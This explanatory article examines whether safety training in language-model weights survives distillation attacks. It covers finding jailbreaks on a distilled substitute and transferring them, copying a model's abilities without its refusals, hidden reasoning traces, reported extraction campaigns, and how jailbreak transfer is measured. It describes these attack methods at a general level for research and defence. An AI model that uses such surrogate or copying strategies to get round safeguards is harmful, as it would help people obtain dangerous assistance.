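# Can safety guardrails in a model's weights withstand attacks that use distillation?

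## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A safety guardrail is any measure that keeps a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from helping people do harm. Developers build some guardrails into the model itself by training it to decline requests for malware or weapons. Others are separate from the model, such as a second program that reads each conversation and blocks dangerous answers. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, a June 2025 paper from New York University, Angell, Brinkmann and He argued that the built-in kind has a weakness that further training cannot fix. Their argument depends on distillation, an ordinary technique for training one model to imitate another. They say an outsider can train a substitute for a protected model using only the protected model's answers to harmless questions, look for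 attacks that work on the substitute, and use them against the original.

Whether that is right depends on what goes on inside a model when it refuses, so the vocabulary comes first.

### How a model learns to refuse

Given any sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. It produces an answer by picking one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. The models that Angell and colleagues studied have between 500 million and 70 billion weights.

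The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer updates each list using that token's own numbers and those of the tokens before it. These lists are the model's representations of the text. Researchers often call them contextual because the word "bank" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The model uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. It computes new representations for each input, using weights that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

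In pretraining, developers show the model enormous amounts of unlabelled text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. The resulting model can continue any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or careful. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by having it imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by pushing it towards answers that people or other models prefer (preference optimisation). Safety training, the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, uses the same two methods.

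A guardrail in a model's weights is a learned tendency to refuse, not a rule that developers wrote into the model. The same weights also hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Much of the dispute over the June argument is about how far developers can change that tendency without changing the rest.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fictional role or persona, some encode it in a cipher or a little-used language, and some attach a string of apparent nonsense found by an automated search. An attack also fails if it disguises the request so heavily that the model misreads it and produces something vague and useless, and Angell and colleagues score it that way. A jailbreak transfers when it was found on one model, the source, and also works on another, the target.

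Transfer matters because attackers do not have equal access to all models. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, then run them privately, inspect their representations and try as many attacks as they like. Companies do not release the weights of closed models, so the public can only send text and receive text back. In a recorded talk, Angell (2026) gave two reasons an attacker might prefer not to search for jailbreaks directly on a closed model: fewer kinds of attack are possible without the weights, and the provider may ban the account. An attacker avoids both problems by finding a jailbreak on a downloadable model that also works on a closed one.

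Closed and downloadable models also differ in the guardrails they can have. A company that runs its own model can check inputs and outputs with classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks and models' internal activity, also distinguishes external guardrails from "endogenous" safeguards inside the model, and notes that small organisations and individual developers who work with downloadable models lack the guardrails that large providers have. The only guardrails they have may be those in the weights.

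### Two ways to distil a model

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A very large network, or an average over many networks, gives the best predictions but is too expensive to run for millions of users, so they wanted to train a small network to learn from the large one.

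Their central observation was that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that recognises pictures may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A student trained on all the teacher's probabilities learns this, while one trained only on the correct label does not.

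In this form of distillation, which one can call probability matching, teacher and student both turn raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $i$ stands for one possible output, which for a language model means one token in its vocabulary. The teacher's raw score for that output is $v_i$ and the student's is $z_i$. The sum over $j$ runs across all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that teacher and student end up with. $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make the cross-entropy $C$ as small as possible:

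$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

$C$ reaches its minimum when $q_i$ equals $p_i$ for every output. The slope of $C$ with respect to a student score $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, so each training step lowers the scores of outputs to which the student gives too much probability and raises the scores of those to which it gives too little.

Distillation raises the temperature because a confident teacher's small probabilities would otherwise have little effect on training. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that the teacher rates as a 3 with probability one in a million and as a 7 with probability one in a billion. That ratio carries information about the shape of this particular 2, but at $T = 1$ it barely affects $C$. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the differences between them affect $C$ more. The student trains at the high temperature and uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

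In one experiment, they distilled a network that reads handwritten digits into a smaller student network and left every 3 out of the examples. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned to do this from the teacher's probabilities for pictures of other digits. So a teacher's behaviour on one kind of input can teach a student how to handle another kind, and the June argument depends on harmless answers doing roughly this. The parallel is loose, though, because the student received the teacher's probability of "3" for every picture, which is a much richer signal than plain text.

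Text is what an outsider gets. In text imitation, the other form of distillation, the teacher writes an answer to a request and the student learns to predict that answer token by token:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The request is $x$, the $n$ tokens of the teacher's answer are $y_1$ to $y_n$, and $t$ is a token's position in the answer. The student's weights are $\theta$, and $q_\theta(y_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's token at position $t$, given the request and the answer so far. $L$ is low when the student assigns high probability to each of the teacher's tokens. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that another model writes the example answers instead of a person.

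If the teacher samples tokens from its own probabilities, token $i$ appears a fraction $p_i$ of the time, so the average of $-\log q_i$ over many samples is the $C$ above at $T = 1$. Training on the teacher's text therefore aims at the same result as training on its probabilities, but it needs more examples because sampling adds noise.

Probability matching requires the teacher's score or probability for every possible token, which a service that returns only text does not provide. It also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies usually do not. Text imitation needs only the teacher's text, which the student can split into its own tokens, so it is the only one of the two objectives available to someone who can only chat with the target. Angell and colleagues used text imitation throughout.

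### The argument, premise by premise

Angell and colleagues do not number their steps. Laid out in order, the argument of June 2025 runs:

1. An outsider can train a substitute on the target's answers to harmless requests.
2. This training makes the substitute represent text more as the target does.
3. Jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text alike.
4. So the target is exposed to jailbreaks that the outsider finds on the substitute, although nobody has asked the target anything harmful along the way.
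5. Stronger safety training cannot remove this exposure, because its source is the representations.

Conclusion: reliable safety needs guardrails outside the weights.

Premise 1 is the least contentious, because a chatbot exists to answer harmless requests and a provider cannot refuse them without giving up the product. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims, which Angell and colleagues tested on downloadable models. They used 20 models to test the link between similarity and transfer, and three teacher-student pairs to test distillation. By "alike" they mean that the two models' internal representations agree on which texts are close to each other. In addition to Premise 3, a jailbreak's strength on the source model helps to predict transfer. Strength here means the average harmfulness score of the responses the jailbreak draws from that model.

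The first three premises support premise 4 only as a comparison. Premise 3 is about *better* transfer, so they imply that distillation leaves the target more exposed than it would be to an attacker with an unrelated model. How much more has to be measured. Premise 4 is most worrying when the target is a closed model, but applying the June results to closed models is an extrapolation, because every target in those experiments was a model whose weights anyone can download.

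The argument becomes ambitious at Premise 5. In their discussion, Angell and colleagues write that guardrails in the weights remain open to distillation-driven attacks "that strengthening these guardrails cannot fix". This combines two claims, that the exposure comes from the representations and that safety training does not change the relevant part of them. The experiments address the first claim, at least indirectly. None of the paper's four listed contributions addresses the second, and testing it would require giving a target stronger safety training and then repeating the attack.

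The second claim is not obvious either. Safety training changes weights, and weights determine representations, so there has to be some reason why safety training could not change the representations enough. The closest thing to a reason in the June paper is the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared representation of the world. If models have to represent text in much the same way to be capable, a developer cannot protect a model by making it represent text differently without also making it worse. That would be a good reason if it held for the part of the representations that jailbreaks exploit, but nobody has shown which part that is. Angell and colleagues describe the specific mechanism as unknown and the flaw in the representations as their hypothesis.

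The conclusion also assumes that a guardrail outside the weights does not share the weakness. Angell and colleagues recommend classifiers because people can audit, tune and upgrade them without touching the model, and because a classifier can check an answer after the model has written it. Those are real advantages, but they do not rule out that an outsider could build a substitute for the classifier too.

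### How the claim changed

Angell and colleagues end the June abstract by claiming that jailbreaks succeed "not merely" because safety training fails to generalise out-of-distribution (to inputs unlike its training examples), but because of "a more fundamental flaw" in the representations that models compute.

In October 2025 they revised the paper and retitled it *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026). The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in 2026. The abstract now ends by attributing jailbreak transfer to "representation alignment" (two models' representations matching, not AI being aligned with human values) rather than calling it "a fragile byproduct of safety training".

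The two sentences sound alike, but the June sentence is about why jailbreaks *succeed* and the October one is about why they *transfer*. Suppose that safety training leaves every model with a gap around role-play because the training examples contained too little of it. A role-play jailbreak would then succeed on each model because safety training generalised poorly, and it would transfer because the models represent role-play in similar ways and so have the gap in the same place. The October sentence could then be true and the June sentence false. The word "flaw" is also used differently. In June the flaw was in the representations, whereas the new abstract treats shared representations and "incidental flaws" as competing explanations of transfer.

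This matters for premise 5, which relies on the June version. If the representations only explain why two models share a weakness, better safety training might still remove it from one of them. A jailbreak developed on a substitute would then fail against that model, however similar the two were.

The conference abstract contains neither premise 5 nor the call for guardrails outside the weights. That alone is weak evidence of a change in thinking, because the June abstract left them out too; both appeared in the discussion at the end of the paper. Angell's talk of February 2026 is better evidence. In it, Angell described jailbreaks as exploiting "some sort of lack of generalization in the model", an explanation that the word "merely" in the June abstract had allowed for but not stressed. Angell also presented consistency training as one possible way to keep up with new attacks as they appear.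 In this form of training, developers teach a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the same request without the disguise.

That is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that strengthening guardrails in the weights cannot help. It fits the milder claim that training reduces the exposure without ending it, which is close to what Angell went on to say. Angell expected models to always have some vulnerability and recommended combining imperfect defences: filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data, training for robustness, and using classifiers on inputs and outputs as the last line of defence. Angell also agreed with a questioner that classifiers are not really available as a defence for downloadable models, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

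## Two kinds of distillation attack: finding jailbreaks on a substitute and copying abilities without safeguards

The defences that Angell recommends all protect the model that an attacker wants to jailbreak. They do much less to stop an attacker who wants to copy that model's abilities into another one. When companies and governments complained of "distillation attacks" in 2026, they usually meant this second case, in which someone collects a closed model's answers in bulk, trains another model on them, and ends up with similar abilities and none of the original's safeguards. The attack in the June paper starts the same way, but uses the new model to find jailbreaks for the original, so evidence about one kind of attack is easy to mistake for evidence about the other.

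### What separates the two routes

In the surrogate attack, the one in the June paper, the attacker finds jailbreaks on a distilled substitute and sends them to the target. The attack works if the target then gives harmful help. In the copying attack, the attacker trains a copy on the target's answers and sends the harmful request to the copy. This attack works if the copy gives better harmful help than the model the attacker started with.

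| | Surrogate route | Copying route |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | An input that makes the target answer a harmful request | A second model with the target's abilities that does not refuse |
| What the attacker asks the target | Harmless requests, then a finished jailbreak | Harmless requests only |
| Which model gives the harmful help | The target | The copy |
| What a robust guardrail would achieve | The target refuses jailbreaks found on the substitute | Students learn little that is dangerous from the target's answers |

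The last row has the largest consequences. A target that refused every harmful request, however disguised, would defeat the surrogate route. It could still be a good teacher for a dangerous copy, because the attacker never asks it for anything harmful and the target's guardrail doesn't apply to the copy. A guardrail can hinder copying only through what it keeps out of the target's answers, so refusing forbidden requests more firmly doesn't help if a student can learn the dangerous skill from permitted answers.

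If the target model were switched off, the attack that uses a substitute to find jailbreaks would end, but a distilled copy would keep working for anyone who had it.

The usual definitions do not separate the two kinds of attack, because they depend on permission. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), published by an industry body for the leading AI developers, distillation is authorised when a company does it internally or an open model's licence allows it. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, limits the term to work done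 for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction. Under OpenAI's definition, an outsider who trains a substitute only to find jailbreaks has committed adversarial distillation.

### Cases that blur the line

An attacker can use one distilled model in both ways. If it answers some harmful requests well and others badly, the attacker can use the good answers directly and, for the other requests, search the model for jailbreaks to use on the more capable target. The kind of attack then depends on which model wrote each harmful answer. A distilled model has to be capable to serve as a copy, but it can serve as a substitute with little knowledge, as long as the inputs that jailbreak it also jailbreak the target.

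When a developer distils its own model, the usual definitions don't count this as an attack, because the developer has permission and no bad intentions. The student may still have weaker safeguards than its teacher if the developer does not repeat the safety training, which is the same result as an attack that copies abilities without safeguards. The developer may also publish the student's weights. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image-generation model into smaller versions with downloadable weights. If a language-model company does the same, outsiders get a ready-made substitute for the closed teacher without sending it any requests. How much the substitute helps them find jailbreaks for the teacher depends on premise 3, that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways.

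A student may refuse some requests because its teacher declined borderline questions or because the student had safety training before distillation. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this complication by starting from versions of downloadable models whose refusals had already been removed, so distillation only added ability. Inheriting some refusals makes a student less useful for copying abilities without safeguards, but it may make the student a better substitute for finding jailbreaks. A substitute that refuses nothing has nothing to jailbreak, and the ideal one would refuse exactly what the target refuses.

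### Substitutes and distillation in image classification

Researchers first studied the surrogate route with adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier labels them wrongly. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind without seeing its weights or training data. They had it label 6,400 images, trained a substitute on those labels and built adversarial examples against the substitute. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of these examples wrong. The same strategy succeeded 96.19% of the time against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

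Those rates do not carry over to jailbreaks. Papernot and colleagues collected the target's labels, which were the decisions they wanted to change, and chose images that would reveal the boundaries between labels. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to map which requests it refuses. Benign distillation does not do this, because it uses only answers to harmless requests. Unlike the image attack, the June argument therefore depends on harmless answers also passing on the target's weak points, which Angell and colleagues tested in their distillation experiment.

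Distillation has also been used as a defence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation. A developer trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and then uses the second network at temperature 1. On one network, this cut the success rate of their attack from 95% to under 0.5%.

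The arithmetic of temperature explains the drop. Take a network that chooses between two labels, and let $g$ be the gap between their raw scores. The probability of the favoured label is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

At $T = 20$, the network needs a gap of 100 to be 99.3% sure, so training produces gaps of about that size. Once the developer sets $T$ to 1, the same gap leaves a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for the other label. The usual attacks calculated how the probability would respond to a small change in each pixel and altered the image accordingly. That response is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is now also about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, and a computer working at normal precision rounds it to zero. The attacker therefore could not tell how to change the pixels, but the network was as easy to mislead as before.

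In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on networks with and without defensive distillation. They also found adversarial examples on an unprotected network that were strong enough to fool the distilled one. Transfer attacks like this get around the defence because the attacker searches on a model where the search still works. A developer who tests a guardrail only with direct attacks could therefore record a large improvement while the model remains vulnerable to transferred ones.

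### A medical copy that stopped refusing

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) is the most direct test of whether refusals survive copying. Jahan and Sun used Meditron-7B, a medical language model, as the teacher, and treated it as if they could only send it prompts and read its answers. They trained Llama 3 8B, a downloadable general model, on 25,000 of the teacher's answers to harmless medical questions. They then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to the teacher, the copy and the untuned Llama model, and a separate classifier labeled each response safe or unsafe. They repeated the test with 5,000 prompts that another model had generated by rewording harmful ones.

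| Model | Answered instead of refusing (50 prompts) | Unsafe (50 prompts) | Unsafe (5,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B (untuned) | 78% | 46% | 47.7% |
| Copy | 94% | 86% | 65.3% |

The copy was the least safe model in both tests. The headline contrast of 86% against 46% comes from 43 of 50 responses against 23 of 50, and the gap shrinks by more than half on the larger set. Many of the 5,000 reworded prompts are variants of the same request, so they are not independent tests.

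The teacher, Meditron, answered only 7 of the 50 prompts, yet the classifier labelled 33 of its responses unsafe, so at least 26 responses were counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either the classifier labelled warnings and partial answers unsafe, or too many responses were counted as refusals. I would therefore put less weight on the teacher's 66% unsafe rate.

 

The refusals themselves are clearer: the teacher declined 43 prompts, the untuned model 11 and the copy 3.

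Jahan and Sun conclude that skill carried over and safety did not. Their evidence about skill is weaker, because they measured it by how closely the copy's answers resembled the teacher's, not by whether the answers were medically correct. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word, the copy's similarity to the teacher was 0.416, and the untuned model's was 0.495. By that measure, training made the model less like its teacher. On a second measure, which compares whole sentences, the copy scored slightly higher than the untuned model, at 0.348 against 0.320. In their discussion, Jahan and Sun give 0.5411 as the BERTScore between the copy and the teacher, but in their results that figure is the score between the copy and its own untuned base.

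The experiment also leaves open whether distillation removed the refusals. Fine-tuning on any harmless medical text might have had the same effect, and training a second student on answers written by people would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The students' unsafe rate was 76% after 5,000 training examples and 86% after 10,000, which fits either explanation.

Jahan and Sun reversed the surrogate attack by searching for jailbreaks on the teacher and using them on the copy. All 100 worked, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the copy already answered 94% of harmful prompts without any jailbreak.

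### How much ability permitted answers carry

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the other half of the copying route, the gain in ability. They trained downloadable models on a guarded model's answers to harmless questions and tested them on eight tasks concerning chemical weapons. Their measure is the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is a score for the quality of a model's responses, $W$ is the weak student before training, $F$ is the same student after training, and $S$ is the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. If the student scores 2 before training and 3.2 afterwards, and the strong model scores 5, the student has recovered 1.2 points of the 3-point gap, or 40%.

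The largest Llama student the researchers tested, with 70 billion weights, recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The smallest, with 8 billion, recovered 24.7%. Students trained on textbooks, or on answers the weak model had written itself, gained little or got worse, so the gains came from the strong model's answers. When the researchers trained the 70-billion-weight student on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, it recovered 71.1% of the same gap.

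These percentages depend on how the responses were scored. The researchers had another model compare each response with reference answers, one part of the task at a time. This grading model's preferences matched those of human experts on 88% of pairs of responses, while always choosing the longer response matched on 72%. The grading model also missed about half of the errors the researchers planted. A single wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure, so recovering 40% of the gap in this score does not mean getting 40% of the way to a procedure that works.

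In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one student on harmful answers, leaving out any that mentioned the chemicals in the test, and another on permitted ones. The first recovered 50.9% of the gap and the second 33.7%, so the guardrail cut the gain by about a third. A better teacher more than made up for this reduction, since the student learned more from Claude 4 Opus's permitted answers than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful ones.

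Adding a guardrail outside the model changed little. Anthropic's demonstration system, which used classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs, refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions that the researchers had used before. The researchers found other questions that it permitted, and a student trained on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on the unguarded model. To stop this, a provider would have to refuse a great deal of ordinary science, and the demonstration system already refused so much that few chemists would have wanted to use it.

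### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can also withhold part of a model's output without refusing requests. Recent models work through a problem in a long internal text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI hides these traces and shows only summaries, because the traces contain steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an experiment on how much protection this gives.

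OpenAI started two students from the same pretrained model. Both learned from a strong teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw what a user would see, including the summaries, and the other saw the full traces. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards correct solutions, and tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. ExploitBench, for example, measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), reported these scores for the largest amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed the students:

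| Benchmark | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with full traces led throughout the table. The order reversed when OpenAI gave the students less room to reason after reinforcement learning. At about 16,000 tokens, the summary student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the full-trace student scored 13.6%. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit how much cyber ability a copy gains, which is fair for students that can reason at length. But the experiment measures only what the hidden traces add, so it leaves open how much a student gains from the visible answers alone.

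Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which took the summary student from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro and shrank a ninefold difference between the students to a factor of about 1.25. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that researchers usually test a defence straight after distillation, whereas a real attacker would keep training. In their experiments, data that anyone could easily get from existing services improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did after reinforcement learning.

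The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI gave its student models only light further training and tested cyber skills, while Javaheri and colleagues studied reasoning ability. OpenAI's remaining lead of 8 to 10 points might shrink with more training, or persist because security work depends more on steps that a summary omits. Either way, a test that stops at distillation, without further training, overstates the protection.

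### The reported campaigns

Companies have also accused each other of copying, and most accusations concern Chinese developers. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, an outside researcher, estimated that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model.

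In April 2026, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that such copying can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He meant guardrails that keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is a different concern from whether a model will help with weapons or malware.

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in September with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They listed reasoning, coding, mathematics and the ability to act as an agent among the skills taken, so the advisory describes attacks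 that copy abilities. They also judged that the Chinese government likely knew.

Anthropic published its own report the same month, attributing seven campaigns to laboratories based in China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Anthropic said Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* covers that report and OpenAI's statement of 30 September. OpenAI had recorded 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning, from more than 4,000 users, over two days in July. It placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign, but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

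In July, before the September reports, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Tom's Hardware reported that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that month it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a test for signs of distillation in Kimi K3 and other downloadable models. Outside researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk gave the models the opening words of reasoning traces from closed models. For certain prompts, Kimi K3 continued in ways strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American one, Inkling, did not resemble Claude in this way. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally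 establish distillation", but the similarities suggest that Kimi K3 may have been distilled from closed models. The negative result for one DeepSeek model does not rule out distillation by the company, since a model can learn from another's final answers without reproducing its hidden reasoning.

The companies' logs are good evidence of who sent requests and how many, though the companies compete with those they accuse. Nobody can tell from the logs how much the resulting models learned. CNAS explains that measuring this would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and that analysts have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars it would cost. It argues that well-run companies would be unlikely to go to the trouble of copying if they gained nothing from it. That is a fair reason to think the accused companies expect a benefit, but it is little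 help in estimating its size.

The logs also cannot show whether the new models are less safe. A company that copies an ability can still give its model safety training before releasing it. The original model's developer has no control over whether the company does this or how well.

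## Do jailbreaks transfer better between similar models?

Jailbreaks found on a substitute model help an attacker only if they also work on the target. According to premise 3, they transfer more often when the two models represent text similarly. Angell and colleagues began by testing this on existing models. They measured how similar each pair was, then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

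### The models, the requests and the scores

Seven of the 20 models belong to the Llama family, seven to Gemma and six to Qwen, and all of them had safety training. The attacks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which makes 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, so the study covers about two million responses.

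In this part of the work, every model received the same inputs, and nobody searched for new jailbreaks. "Source" and "target" only indicate which model's scores predict the other's. In the surrogate route, the attacker instead tailors jailbreaks to the substitute, and these may depend more on that model's peculiarities.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each response against the request as it was before the jailbreak disguised it. A refusal or useless answer scored 0, and full, useful help scored 1. Angell and colleagues wanted a strict judge because weaker ones count anything other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

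They summarised the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ in two ways:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \delta = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

A jailbreak's strength is the mean $\mu$ of its ten scores, which shows how reliably it works. Its success is the maximum $\delta$, which shows whether it works at all in ten tries. If a model refuses seven times, gives half-useful help twice (0.5 each) and helps fully once, the strength is 0.2 and the success is 1. The two often differ a lot. For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a researcher who sampled a single response could have recorded either extreme.

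### Similarity as shared neighbours

Representations from different models can't always be compared number by number, because they can differ in length. The 8-billion-weight Llama models, for example, use 4,096 numbers for each token, and the 70-billion-weight ones use 8,192. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by borrowing a measure that Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola had used in 2024 to support their Platonic representation hypothesis.

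The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that models will develop increasingly similar representations, even when they learn from different material, such as text and images. Its name alludes to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If the hypothesis holds, language models from rival companies should increasingly place the same texts close together in their representations, without any coordination. Angell and colleagues argue that if jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how a model represents its input, models with similar representations should share the flaw.

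To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the representation of the last token four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction they found the 100 others whose representations lay closest, and drew an arrow to each. Calling the two models' sets of arrows $G_A$ and $G_B$, their similarity is the number of arrows in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

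$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

An invented example has four instructions, which ask for a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a poem and a wedding speech. Each instruction has one neighbour instead of 100.

| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem | Wedding speech | Wedding speech |
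| Wedding speech | Poem | Bread recipe |

Three arrows appear in both models and five appear in at least one, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

With 100 neighbours, a score of 0.5 means two models share about 67 of them. Unrelated models would share about one by chance and score roughly 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a score above 0.5.

The measure works for models of any size, however they split text into tokens, but it requires access to their internal activity, so an attacker cannot calculate how similar a substitute is to a closed target. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) instead compares models by their behaviour, and uses existing test results from some models to predict how susceptible another is to jailbreaks.

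### Ranking jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model separates the jailbreaks that work on the target from those that fail. They counted a jailbreak as working if its success score on the target was at least 0.5. They scored the separation with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen working jailbreak was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

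Here is another invented example:

| Jailbreak | Strength on the source | Works on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | No |
| C | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | 0.2 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

Two working jailbreaks (A and C) and three failing ones (B, D and E) make six pairs. A is stronger than all three failing jailbreaks, while C is stronger than D and E but weaker than B. The working jailbreak is stronger in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

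Angell and colleagues calculated the AUROC in both directions for each pair of models and averaged the two, because their similarity measure is symmetric.

### Similar pairs and dissimilar pairs

Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between highly similar models, but they also transferred strongly between some pairs with low similarity. A similar substitute therefore looks dependable for an attacker, though a dissimilar one sometimes works too. In the February 2026 talk, Angell called the overall correlation loose.

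*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests why dissimilar models might share jailbreaks. It proves, for a simple setting, that two networks can compute the same outputs through different representations. An attack through the input then transfers between them, but an attack that directly alters the internal activity does not.

Jailbreaks can transfer between models that represent texts differently. Suppose a text is reduced to two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a model refuses when their sum passes some limit. One network stores the two numbers as they are. Another stores $3x_1$ and $x_2$, and divides the first by three before adding. Both refuse exactly the same texts, and a jailbreak works through the text, so every jailbreak for one works on the other. But the distances between texts differ. In the first network, a text at $(0,0)$ is closer to one at $(1,0)$ than to one at $(0,2)$.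 In the second, those two texts are at $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the one at $(0,2)$ is closer. Similar representations may make transfer more likely, but transfer does not require them.

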